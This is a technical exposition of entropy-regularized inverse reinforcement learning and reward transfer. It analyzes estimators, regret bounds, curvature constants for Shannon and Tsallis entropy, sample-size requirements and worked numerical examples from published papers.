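The learner has n₁ transitions generated by the expert in the source and n₂ transitions generated by any policy in the target, without rewards. The target may have its own discount factor γ₂ and temperature τ₂. Rewards are in units of the source temperature. The penalty in each environment is the KL divergence from a known reference policy. If the reference is uniform, this penalty equals the Shannon regularizer up to a constant.

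Two equations determine the target policy. For the source, let u(s,a) be the logarithm of the expert's action probability relative to the reference policy, minus g(s), and let T average a function of state and action over the next state and the anchor's action there. The source equation is

b₁(q₁) = u + γ₁Tq₁ − q₁ = 0.

Its solution gives the anchored reward r(s,a) = q₁(s,a) − Σ_a′ m(a′|s) q₁(s,a′) + g(s). For the target, let Ω(q₂) denote the optimal regularized value of a state given the action values q₂. The target equation is

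b₂(q₁, q₂) = r + γ₂PΩ(q₂) − q₂ = 0,

where r is the reward computed from q₁. The optimal target policy is the softmax of q₂ at temperature τ₂, weighted by the reference policy.

A modular estimator solves the source equation, fixes the resulting reward and then solves the target equation. If it solves the source equation only approximately, the remaining residual becomes an error in the target's reward. The coupled estimator of Hao and colleagues solves both equations as a single saddle-point problem:

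min over q₁, q₂, max over l₁, l₂ of ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁(q₁)⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂(q₁, q₂)⟩,

with sample averages in place of the expectations. The functions l₁ and l₂ put weight on the pairs where the residuals are large, so the minimization has to make the residuals small. The general version also has a penalty on q₁, but the finite-sample theorem omits it.

With infinite data, both estimators find the same solution. The difference shows up when q₁ is slightly wrong. Near the solution, the coupled system in effect replaces the target residual by

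b₂(q₁, q₂) + (I − M)(I − γ₁T)⁻¹ b₁(q₁),

where M averages over the anchor's actions. With the true transition laws, q₁ cancels from this expression, so an imperfect fit in the source has no first-order effect on the target. Sampling error in the transition laws still affects both estimators equally to first order. If the modular estimator solves its source equation exactly on the data, its additional error term is zero, and coupling offers no first-order advantage.

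### Coverage and rates

The finite-sample theorem assumes finite classes of candidate functions that contain the true solutions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the coupled estimate satisfies

‖q̂₂ − q₂‖² ≤ 4M₁ √(2 log(2N₁/δ)/n₁) + 4M₂ √(2 log(2N₂/δ)/n₂).

The norm is an average over the target data, and N₁ and N₂ count combinations of candidate functions. The constants M₁ and M₂ contain the coverage requirements, expressed as the largest ratio of how often some policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

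Both the target data and the source data must cover the state-action pairs that the optimal target policy visits. The source data must cover them because the expert's choices are the only information about rewards. If the optimal target policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the source data, the coverage ratio is 100. The source data must also cover the states the anchor policy would visit in the source environment, and the expert must take the anchor's actions often enough. The bound contains no principal angle because the anchor already resolves the reward ambiguity that the angles measure.

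Hao and colleagues prove that the policy's regret is at most a constant times the value error ‖q̂₂ − q₂‖. The constant grows as the target temperature or the smallest action probability under the optimal policy falls. Since the theorem bounds the squared error by terms of order n^(−1/2), the regret bound falls only like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as much data from each environment.

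The regret identity for regularized problems suggests a faster rate. For Shannon entropy, the regret is τ₂ times the KL divergence between the learned and the optimal policy, averaged over the states that the learned policy visits. In each state, τ₂ times this divergence is at most the largest squared error of q̂₂ over actions, divided by 2τ₂. If the target data cover every action in the states that the learned policy visits, the regret is at most proportional to ‖q̂₂ − q₂‖², which falls like n^(−1/2). This is a deduction from the identity and needs coverage of the learned policy, whereas the paper's theorem needs coverage only of the optimal policy.

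The main analysis also treats the expert's policy as known. An extension to estimated policies adds an error term of order n^(−1/4), where n is the number of demonstrations. Coupling does not remove this term's first-order effect, but a further correction to the target equation can.

The experiment uses a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. Hao and colleagues changed the clinical transition probabilities to create the target and used giving no treatment as the anchor action. They kept the target data at 25,000 episodes of 20 steps and varied the source data between 2,500 and 12,500 episodes. With the fewest source episodes, they measured:

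| Target temperature | Error in q₂, modular | Error in q₂, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.41 | 3.17 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 4.06 | 1.02 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.59 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling reduces the mean squared errors by 41% to 75%, but the regret by only 1% to 4%. This can happen because an error shared by all actions in a state changes the state's estimated value without changing the policy. In this simulator, coupling therefore helps little if someone only wants a good target policy.

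The anchor action matters for estimation as well. A variant of the coupled method had almost the same average error in q₁ but a four times larger error for the no-treatment action, which is the anchor. Its reward error was also about four times larger, because every recovered reward is a difference from the anchor. An action that the expert rarely takes is therefore a poor anchor, even if its true reward is known.

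### Hedging across the rewards that fit

Without a second source or a reliable anchor, a user can still look for a policy that does reasonably well under all the rewards that fit. Suppose that r^E and −r^E are the only candidates in the two-state example. In the target, only the probability of staying in state 0 differs between the policies below:

| Policy | Probability of staying | Regret if the reward is r^E | Regret if it is −r^E |
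|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for r^E | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Optimal for the mean, zero | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.084 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.66 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Optimal for −r^E | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0 |

An algorithm that returns an arbitrary fitting reward may produce the result in the last row. Planning for the mean gives the lowest average regret, 0.051. The policy in the third row has half the worst-case regret of the policy that is optimal for r^E.

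Researchers have developed this approach mainly for experts without regularization, where the set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set, is even larger. Metelli and colleagues characterized the whole set in 2021, and the assumption about fitting rewards that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention for the unregularized setting comes from that work.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) minimize the average regret in the target. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the optimal policy for the average reward. This average is difficult to define because the feasible set is unbounded. They show that limiting every reward to the interval from −1 to 1 gives some expert policies more weight than others, so they instead limit the optimal values and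 the advantages of actions, which gives all relevant policies equal weight in the source.

For an unregularized, deterministic expert, the average is, up to rescaling, 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there. For an expert with Shannon entropy, it is τ log π, because the undetermined V ranges over a set symmetric around zero and so averages to zero. In the two-state example, τ log π is constant, which gives the second row of the table if the entropy term is kept in the target. Lazzati and Metelli evaluate target policies without that term, so under a constant reward all policies score the same.

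For a deterministic expert, log(k/δ)/p trajectories are enough to recover this reward exactly with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of states the expert visits and p is the smallest probability of visiting any one of them during a trajectory. With k = 100, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 760 trajectories. The result assumes that trajectories are at least as long as the number of states.

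In the source environment, a policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the expert's reward. In a target environment, a low average regret does not bound the regret for the expert's reward, and the equal weighting of policies may also fail there. The method rewards the expert's actions rather than their consequences. In one experiment, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the movement actions in a grid, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. The resulting policies largely repeated the expert's actions. That is appropriate if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if it was trying to reach a particular place.

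*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the policy that minimizes the largest regret over the feasible set. This largest regret bounds the loss for the true reward and shows whether the demonstrations are sufficient for the intended target. Computing the policy is hard in general because it involves maximizing a convex function over the feasible set.

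Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest value difference over all rewards that fit the constraints and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the width of the interval. The number of trajectories it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows like 1/(ε²ξ²), where ε is the additional error from finite data and ξ is a margin by which some reward must satisfy all the constraints. An exactly optimal expert leaves no such margin, because no reward can make it better than optimal. The user must therefore allow the expert to be suboptimal by at least ξ.

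In a small driving example, Lazzati and Metelli combined six demonstrations and comparisons that were consistent with a known reward. The true value difference between two policies was 0.39, and the rewards that fit the data gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint of this range, 0.2, could be off by at most 0.82, whereas the difference under an arbitrary reward that fits could be off by as much as 1.64. Because the range contains zero, the data are not enough to tell which policy is better.

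## How large the constants are

For two source environments, the transfer guarantee multiplies the estimation error ε̂ by 1/(ησ) and by a factor that depends on the angle θ₂. The numerical examples so far used ησ = 1, the most favorable value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive explicit values of η and σ for both entropies. With two states and two actions, these values make 1/(ησ) about 6 × 10¹⁷ for Shannon entropy and 9 × 10¹¹ for Tsallis-1/2 entropy. Almost all of this size comes from cautious estimates, not from any difficulty of transfer in the example.

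### Formulas for η and σ

The effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the penalty h is strongly convex with constant c in the 1-norm, then one can take η = cν_min/H². The factor ν_min accounts for rarely visited states. The effect of a policy change accumulates over time, so the occupancy measure can move up to H times as far as the policy. Strong convexity involves the squared distance, which gives the factor 1/H².

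For Shannon entropy, c = τ. The Tsallis-1/2 penalty has constant τ/2 in the Euclidean norm, and converting this to the 1-norm costs a factor |A|. Therefore

η = τν_min/H² (Shannon),  η = τν_min/(2|A|H²) (Tsallis-1/2).

The dual constant σ depends on how fast the gradient of h̄ changes near the boundary, where some action has a very small probability. Let π_min be a lower bound on the action probabilities of every policy that is optimal for some reward in the class. The entries of the Hessian of h̄ are then at most τ/(ν_min π_min) for Shannon and τ/(ν_min π_min^{3/2}) for Tsallis. Multiplying either bound by |S||A| gives a Lipschitz constant for the gradient.

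The lower regret bound also requires a small step away from the optimal occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour choose the step so that no action probability falls below π_min/2. For τ < D, where D is the diameter of the reward class, they obtain

σ = ν_min π_min/(2D|S||A|) (Shannon),  σ = ν_min π_min^{3/2}/(2√2 D|S||A|) (Tsallis-1/2).

### The smallest action probability

Let R be the largest absolute value of any reward in the class. With Shannon entropy, the agent receives between −R and R in reward at each step and an entropy bonus between 0 and τ log|A|. The value q(s,a) therefore lies between −RH and (R + τ log|A|)H. In the softmax formula, the numerator is at least exp(−RH/τ) and the denominator is at most |A| · |A|^H · exp(RH/τ), so

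π(a|s) ≥ exp(−2RH/τ) / |A|^{1+H}.

For Tsallis-1/2 entropy, π(a|s) = (τ/(x_s − q(s,a)))², and we need an upper bound on x_s − q(s,a). The most likely action has probability at least 1/|A|, so x_s exceeds the largest q-value by at most τ√|A|. The bonus per step is less than 2τ√|A|, so the largest and smallest q-values differ by at most (2R + 2τ√|A|)H. Adding the two and using H ≥ 1 gives

π(a|s) ≥ 1 / [(2R/τ + 3√|A|)H]².

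In both cases, the values of two actions can differ by an amount proportional to RH. The Shannon expert's probability of choosing the worse action falls exponentially in this difference divided by τ, while the Tsallis expert's falls only as the inverse square of that ratio.

Such large differences occur, for example, when one action leads permanently to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. With γ = 0.99, the values of the two actions differ by 99. At τ = 1, the Tsallis expert then picks the worse action with probability 0.0001, and the Shannon expert does so with probability about 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for anyone to observe that choice.

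Substituting the two lower bounds into σ gives the explicit guarantee for two sources. Under every transition law, the transfer regret is at most

2H² D|S||A|^{2+H} exp(2RH/τ) · ε̂ / (ν_min² τ sin²(θ₂/2))

for Shannon entropy, and at most

4√2 H⁵ D|S||A|² (2R/τ + 3√|A|)³ · ε̂ / (ν_min² τ sin²(θ₂/2))

for Tsallis-1/2 entropy. In the Tsallis bound, two of the five powers of H come from η and three from the smallest action probability.

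### The constants in the two-state setting

Take two states, two actions, a uniform starting distribution, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. The reward class contains all rewards whose absolute values sum to at most one, so R = 1 and D = 2. As before, ν_min = (1 − γ)/2 = 0.05.

The smallest action probabilities are bounded below by e⁻²⁰/2¹¹ = 1.0 × 10⁻¹² for Shannon and 1/62.4² = 0.00026 for Tsallis. The constants are then

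- Shannon: η = 0.05/100 = 0.0005 and σ = 0.05 · 1.0 × 10⁻¹²/16 = 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵;
- Tsallis-1/2: η = 0.05/400 = 0.000125 and σ = 0.05/(22.6 · 62.4³) = 9.1 × 10⁻⁹.

The following table splits 1/(ησ) into its factors.

| Source of the factor | Shannon | Tsallis-1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity of h | 1 | 4 |
| Horizon, H² | 100 | 100 |
| Rare states, 1/ν_min² | 400 | 400 |
| Size of the problem and reward class | 16 | 23 |
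| Smallest action probability | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10⁵ |
| Product, 1/(ησ) | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 8.8 × 10¹¹ |

The expert reward in the running example is outside this class because the absolute values of its entries sum to 2. It belongs to the larger class of all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, which has R = 1 and D = 4. Using that class doubles both products.

With the most informative second source (β = 0.75), the estimation error would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ for Shannon and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Tsallis to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in every target. Without any data, the linear bound of 2d limits the regret to 4 for any two rewards in the class.

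The constants for the two entropies differ far more with a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, ν_min falls to 0.005, and 1/(ησ) becomes about 10¹²⁷ for Shannon entropy and 9 × 10¹⁸ for Tsallis entropy.

### Where the bounds are loose

In the example, the geometric step overestimates the distance by at most a factor of two. This inflates the regret bound by at most a factor of four, so the step is not the reason the constants are large.

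The estimate of η contributes much more. In the example's target, the expert reward and its reverse are 1.51 apart, so the upper regret bound is 1.51²/(2 · 0.0005), or about 2,290, while the true regret is 0.481.

Much of this gap is easy to remove. As shown earlier, strong convexity also holds without ν_min, which gives η = τ/H² = 0.01. This doubles to 0.02 because the entries of μ − μ′ sum to zero, so its squared 1-norm is at least twice its squared Euclidean norm. With η = 0.02, which is still valid for every transition law, the regret bound falls from 2,290 to 57. For the example's target alone, minimizing the curvature of h̄ over all policies and directions gives η ≈ 0.7 and a regret bound of 1.6.

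The estimate of σ is looser still. In the first source, P⁰, actions don't affect the next state, so the values of two actions differ only by their immediate rewards. Within the class that difference is at most 1, so the Shannon expert picks each action with probability at least 0.27, whereas the general bound guarantees only 10⁻¹². The state frequencies under P⁰ are fixed at 0.725 and 0.275, so we can compute σ exactly as the smallest value of 2ν(s)π(0|s)π(1|s). This is 2 · 0.275 · 0.27 · 0.73 = 0.108, about 3 × 10¹³ times the guaranteed value of σ.

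With η = 0.7 and σ = 0.108, 1/(ησ) would be 13 instead of 6 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem's constant is a poor indicator of how hard transfer is in this example. This calculation does not replace the theorem, which needs a σ that is valid in both sources and an η that is valid in every target.

Part of the slack in π_min is avoidable in general. The Shannon bound compares an agent that receives no entropy bonus with one that always receives the full bonus. But an agent can always play uniformly and collect the full bonus at every step, and no policy collects more. If all rewards lie between r_lo and r_hi, the optimal values of any two states therefore differ by at most (r_hi − r_lo)H, and so do the q-values of any two actions in a state. This gives

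π(a|s) ≥ exp(−(r_hi − r_lo)H/τ) / |A|

for Shannon entropy, without the factor |A|^H. For Tsallis-1/2 entropy, the same argument bounds x_s − q(s,a) by τ√|A| + (r_hi − r_lo)H.

In the class above, r_hi − r_lo is at most 1, so the lower bounds on the action probabilities rise to 0.000023 for Shannon and 0.0077 for Tsallis. The constant 1/(ησ) falls to 2.8 × 10¹⁰ for Shannon and 5.4 × 10⁹ for Tsallis. The Tsallis constant is now only five times smaller than the Shannon constant, rather than 720,000 times smaller. The exponential still dominates for long horizons, as the example with permanent consequences shows it must.

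Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, describe their results as sufficient conditions for the worst case, and leave open when the constants can be improved. Their gridworld experiment, in which transfer improved with θ₂, is far outside the range where the guarantee is informative. It used Shannon entropy with τ = 0.3 and a reward class so large that R = 1,000, so the factor exp(2RH/τ) alone exceeds e^6,600.

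A guarantee based on the curvature at the expert's actual reward need not cover such extreme rewards. Both *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and Villin et al. take this approach, which also removes the assumption that every policy visits every state.

### What temperature does

Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so temperature matters only relative to the size of the rewards. Accordingly, R and D appear in the explicit bounds only as R/τ and D/τ.

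As τ falls, the expert takes poor actions less often and both bounds get worse. The next table shows 1/(ησ) for the reward class above. As a simple measure of how much an expert reveals, the last column gives the number of visits to a state needed to estimate a difference of 1 between the values of two actions with a standard error of 0.1. For a Shannon expert that picks the worse action with probability p, this number is 100τ²/(p(1 − p)).

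| τ | 1/(ησ), Shannon | 1/(ησ), Tsallis-1/2 | Visits needed, Shannon expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁹⁷ | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 22,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 × 10³⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 270 |
| 1 | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 510 |
| 10 | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 40,000 |

(The last row uses a variant of σ that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give for τ ≥ 2D/√(|S||A|), with τ in place of D in the denominator.)

The Shannon constant improves steadily as τ increases, but the number of visits needed to estimate the reward is large when τ is either very low or very high. At τ = 0.1 the expert almost never picks the worse action. At τ = 10 it picks the worse action 47.5% of the time, which takes a great deal of data to distinguish from 50%. An expert is most informative when its temperature is somewhat below the differences in value being measured.

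The constants and the visits are consistent, because 1/(ησ) measures regret per unit of estimation error. A high temperature lowers this constant, but it also lowers the expert's regret under a wrong reward, so the learner needs a smaller ε̂ to rule that reward out. A smaller constant is therefore not a reason to prefer a noisier expert.

In practice the learner may not know τ. Villin and colleagues treat a wrongly assumed temperature as misspecification, which adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The mistake can be harmless. A learner that assumes twice the true temperature recovers twice the reward, up to the usual ambiguity, if the reward class is large enough. Optimizing this reward in the target with the doubled temperature gives the same policy as using the correct reward and temperature. The error matters if the user changes the temperature in the target, or removes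 the penalty from some environments but not others.

### Comparing the two entropies

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude from their bounds that a transferable reward is easier to recover with Tsallis regularization. The guarantee is stronger with Tsallis regularization at low temperatures and long horizons, but at τ = 10 the Shannon constant in the table is about 30 times smaller than the Tsallis constant.

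The regrets in the two bounds also include different penalties, so a regret of 0.1 under one regularizer is not the same loss as a regret of 0.1 under the other. At τ = 1, the two experts are not equally random, as their different responses to a bad action show.

When both agents optimize −r^E with τ = 1 in the target of the running example, the regret is 0.48 with Shannon entropy and 0.43 with Tsallis-1/2 entropy. If we leave out the penalties and count only the expert reward, the agents lose nearly the same amount relative to the policies that are optimal for r^E, 0.30 with Shannon and 0.29 with Tsallis-1/2.

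The Tsallis expert has no advantage in the first source either. Its exact σ there is 0.099, slightly below the Shannon expert's 0.108, because the action values differ too little for the policies' tails to matter. Whether people or other real experts behave more like one model or the other is an empirical question, and a designer cannot make the recovered rewards more transferable by choosing a different entropy for the analysis.

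## From demonstrations to estimation error

The transfer guarantees assume a reward r̂ under which every expert is ε̂-optimal in its own source environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an algorithm that learns such a reward from demonstrations, and they bound the number of demonstrations it needs. Together with the transfer theorems, this bound relates the amount of data to the regret in a new environment.

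### The multi-expert algorithm

Suppose the learner has N trajectories of m steps from each of K experts, who share the reward r^E but act under different dynamics P⁰, …, P^{K−1}. Counting how often expert k visits each state-action pair, with the usual discounting, gives the empirical occupancy measure

μ̂_k(s,a) = ((1 − γ)/N) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t 1{s_t = s and a_t = a in trajectory i}.

The learner then looks for the reward that makes the recorded behavior as close to optimal as possible, by minimizing

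Σ_k SubOpt_{P^k}(r, μ̂_k)

over all r whose absolute values sum to at most one. Each term is a maximum of functions that are affine in r, so the problem is convex. Since the gradient of the optimal value is the optimal occupancy measure, the gradient of the sum is Σ_k (RL_{P^k}(r) − μ̂_k). This is the difference between what optimal agents would do under r and what the experts did.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward r₀ and repeats four steps:

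1. For each source k, run a reinforcement learning algorithm that returns a nearly optimal policy for the current reward r_t.
2. Simulate this policy in source k and compute its empirical occupancy measure μ̂_{k,t}.
3. Add up the differences between learner and experts, g_t = Σ_k (μ̂_{k,t} − μ̂_k).
4. Move the reward to r_t − αg_t, where α is the step size. If this point lies outside the reward class, replace it with the nearest point inside.

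The update lowers the reward of state-action pairs that the learner visits more often than the experts do, and raises the reward of pairs that it visits less often. After computing T rewards, the algorithm returns their average as r̂.

Consider the first update in the two-state example with β = 0.1, starting from the zero reward and with unlimited data. Under P⁰, the expert chooses its actions evenly and so does an agent without any reward, so this source contributes nothing. Under P¹, the expert picks action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.476 instead of 0.5, which gives

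g = (0.0071, −0.0064, −0.0003, −0.0003).

The update therefore makes action 1 in state 0 more rewarding than action 0, although the two have equal reward under r^E. Later iterations correct this through the first source. Once the rewards differ, an optimal agent under P⁰ prefers one action, but the expert there showed no preference, so the gradient from P⁰ pushes the two rewards back together. Only a reward that favors state 1 itself fits both experts.

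With finite data, noise can hide this signal. In a single trajectory, the discounted frequency of action 0 in state 0 has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so reducing the noise in that entry to the size of the signal takes more than 100 trajectories from P¹.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every expert is ε̂-optimal under r̂ if the learner uses

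N = 128 K log(6|S||A|/δ)/ε̂² demonstrations per expert,
m = log(16K/ε̂)/log(1/γ) steps per demonstration,
T = 256 K²/ε̂² iterations.

The step size is ε̂/(16K²), and each policy in the first step must be within ε̂/(4K) of optimal. The number of simulated trajectories per iteration is the same as N except for a larger logarithm.

The proof limits four errors to ε̂/4 each, one of which comes from the demonstrations. Because the absolute values of r's entries sum to at most one, replacing the true occupancy measures with the empirical ones changes the objective by no more than the largest error in any entry of the summed measures. Stopping after m steps adds at most γ^m per expert. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent variables strays from its mean, shows that the sampling error is of order √(K/N). The same argument covers the simulated trajectories,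 and the imperfect policies from the first step contribute at most another ε̂/4.

The last error comes from stopping after T updates. The proof bounds it using Martin Zinkevich's 2003 result on online gradient descent. Even if the objective changes at every step, the average loss of the iterates exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most DG/√T, where D is the diameter of the class and G bounds the length of the gradients. With D = 2 and G = 2K, the excess is at most 4K/√T. The bound also holds when the fixed choice is r^E, whose loss is at most zero apart from sampling error because no policy does better than the expert under r^E. By convexity, the bound extends from the iterates to their average.

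The argument bounds the sum of the K experts' suboptimalities by ε̂, so with two sources their average is at most ε̂/2. The two-source guarantee holds with this average in place of ε̂, which halves the published regret bound.

### The sample size for the small example

We can now compute how much data the published results require in the two-state, two-action setting. With the most informative second source (β = 0.75, θ₂ = 35.8°) and Shannon entropy at τ = 1, the two-source theorem guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if ε̂ is at most 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰, as found earlier. With K = 2, |S||A| = 4 and a failure probability of 0.05, the number of demonstrations per expert is

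N = 256 · log(480)/ε̂² ≈ 7 × 10⁴²,

or about 1.4 × 10⁴³ in total, each 467 steps long. The algorithm would also need about 5 × 10⁴² iterations.

These figures apply to rewards whose absolute values sum to at most one. The running example's r^E belongs to a larger class, in which the absolute values can sum to four. This larger bound multiplies N by 16, and the doubling of 1/(ησ) multiplies it by another four. The same proof then gives about 5 × 10⁴⁴ demonstrations per expert.

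The next table repeats the calculation for the unit class with the other constants found earlier.

| Constants | 1/(ησ) | Required ε̂ | Demonstrations per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, as published | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 × 10⁴² |
| Tsallis-1/2, as published | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| Shannon, better bound on action probabilities | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
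| Shannon, curvature of the first source and the target | 13 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁹ |

The last row is only an illustration, because its constants don't hold for every source and target. Large constants are only part of the problem. Even with 1/(ησ) = 13, the learner would need three billion demonstrations from each expert, because N grows with the square of 1/ε̂.

These numbers don't measure how hard the example is. Suppose a learner knows both transition laws and estimates the reward from how often the experts choose each action in each state. By a second-order calculation, its expected regret in the running example's target is about 0.6/n after n observed steps in each source. One trajectory of 467 steps from each expert would bring the expected regret to about 0.001. The guarantee needs 10⁴³ trajectories to ensure a regret 100 times as large.

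### The gridworld experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in a 6 × 6 grid with four movement actions and wind. The agent moves as intended with probability 1 − β, and the wind pushes it one cell further with probability β. The wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, with the same strength β of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

They drew ten expert rewards at random, each assigning +1 or −1 to ten randomly chosen state-action pairs. For every reward and wind strength, they computed the experts' policies with Shannon entropy and τ = 0.3 and generated between 10³ and 10⁶ demonstrations of 100 steps from each expert. They ran the algorithm for 30,000 iterations, then optimized the recovered reward in two target environments. One had south wind at full strength. The other had no wind but permuted actions; for example, the action for moving right moved the agent down.

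The results, which the paper presents only as plots, agree with the theory. Stronger wind increased θ₂ between the two sources. The recovered reward was closer to the expert reward when θ₂ was larger and when there were more demonstrations. Transfer to both targets also improved, and the angle had a stronger effect in the target with permuted actions, where copying the expert's moves would fail. But changing the wind also changes the experts' behavior and the curvature constants, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the angle.

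The reward class is so large that the algorithm's guarantee is as uninformative here as the transfer bound. After 30,000 iterations, the optimization term DG/√T alone is 46, while the entries of the expert rewards are at most one in absolute value.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also found that the algorithm needed many demonstrations. They attribute this to overfitting, since the algorithm fits the empirical occupancy measure, including its random errors. One way this can happen is through violations of the flow constraints. A true occupancy measure satisfies these constraints exactly, so adding a shaping term of source k to the reward leaves the suboptimality in that source unchanged. Because an empirical occupancy measure satisfies them only approximately, adding c times a shaping term u changes the empirical objective in source k by c⟨u, μ − μ̂_k⟩, where μ is any occupancy measure under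 P^k. This change is linear in c, so source k alone would push the reward without bound along u or −u, depending on chance.

Only the other source opposes this drift. For the least favorable u, its resistance is proportional to sin²θ₂, so it is very weak when θ₂ is small. This is consistent with the experiment, which also found that the recovered reward depended heavily on the initial reward when θ₂ was small. A learner who knows the dynamics could avoid the drift by estimating each expert's policy from its action frequencies and computing that policy's occupancy measure, which satisfies the constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest a smaller reward class as a remedy.

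### A faster rate

The theorem above guarantees an estimation error of order 1/√N. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two authors, improves this to 1/N for a single expert with Shannon entropy.

The slow rate comes from the overly pessimistic assumption that the expert's regret under r̂ grows in proportion to the sampling error. In the one-state example with rewards 0 and 2 and τ = 1, the expert picks the worse action with probability 0.119. After 1,000 choices, the observed frequency typically differs from this by about 0.010. If it is 0.129, the learner infers a reward difference of 1.91 instead of 2, and the expert's regret under the inferred reward is 0.0005. The earlier argument gives a bound of about 0.04 because it multiplies the frequency error by the size of the rewards.

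This happens for the same reason that the upper regret bound is quadratic. Sampling noise shifts the minimizer of the learner's smooth objective by a distance of order 1/√N, and this shift raises the true objective only by order 1/N.

The theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers problems that end after a fixed number of steps, with reward and entropy measured as totals over all steps, not per-step averages. States and actions can be continuous. The reward must be a weighted sum of d known, bounded features with a bounded weight vector θ. Let L(θ) be the suboptimality objective for infinite data, up to a constant. Let θ* be its minimizer and C its Hessian at θ*. The main assumption is that C is positive definite, which means the expert's behavior identifies all d weights. If it doesn't, the analysis still works after removing the undetermined directions.

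With probability at least 1 − δ, and for large enough N, the squared error (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀC(θ̂ − θ*) is at most a constant times

d* log(1/δ)/N + B² log²(1/δ)/(λN²).

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of C, and B bounds the total features along a trajectory. The effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣC⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the total features along the expert's trajectories. If the true reward belongs to the class, the expert's regret under the recovered reward satisfies a bound of the same form. This regret is the estimation error ε̂, which equals τ times the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions.

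### Self-concordance

To use curvature at θ*, the proof has to show that the curvature stays similar nearby. This was the difficulty with the dual constant σ, which had to be valid for the whole reward class and was therefore tiny. The new proof uses pseudo-self-concordance instead. A convex function f has this property with constant M if its third derivatives satisfy

|D³f(θ)[ξ, ξ, ω]| ≤ M ‖ω‖₂ · D²f(θ)[ξ, ξ]

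for all θ and all directions ξ and ω. The left side measures how fast the curvature along ξ changes as θ moves along ω. The inequality limits this change relative to the curvature itself, so over a distance x the curvature can grow or shrink by at most a factor e^{Mx}.

For entropy-regularized IRL, the property follows from explicit formulas for the derivatives. The feature advantage of an action is the future features it leads to, minus the average under the current policy. Let Z be the sum of these advantages along a trajectory, with components Z_ξ and Z_ω along ξ and ω. The second derivative is E[Z_ξ²]/τ and the third is E[Z_ξ² Z_ω]/τ². If the length of Z never exceeds A, the third derivative is at most A‖ω‖₂/τ times the second, so the property holds with M = A/τ.

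With one state, two actions, a reward difference of x and τ = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action, and M = 1. The curvature is about 5,500 times smaller at x = 10 than at x = 0, but it changes only by a factor of about e between x = 10 and x = 11. Therefore, once the learner's estimate is within τ/A of the true weights, the curvature at the estimate matches the curvature at the true weights up to a factor of about e.

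The rest of the proof is short. Let Δ be the difference between the observed and the true average features. The empirical objective is L(θ) − ⟨θ, Δ⟩, which has the same curvature as L. Comparing the gradients at θ̂ and θ* gives

(1 − 1/e) · (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀC(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ ⟨θ̂ − θ*, Δ⟩,

provided that θ̂ is close enough to θ*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of θ̂ − θ*, measured with C, is then at most 1.6 times the length of Δ, measured with C⁻¹. The expected square of the latter length is exactly d*/N.

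How large N must be depends on λ. In the case with x = 10, 1/λ is about 22,000, and N must exceed a multiple of that. Since 1/λ is also the average number of choices it takes to see the worse action once, the local theory begins to apply only when the data contain some of the expert's rare choices. A second version of the theorem removes this condition but introduces extra factors that grow with the size of the rewards relative to τ.

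### The lower bound and the cost of random transitions

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves a lower bound. For any method of estimating θ and all sufficiently large N, there is an expert for which the squared error above is at least a constant times τd/N with probability at least one half. This holds even if the learner already knows θ up to an arbitrarily small neighborhood. When transitions are deterministic and the true reward belongs to the class, d* equals τd, so the upper bound's rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

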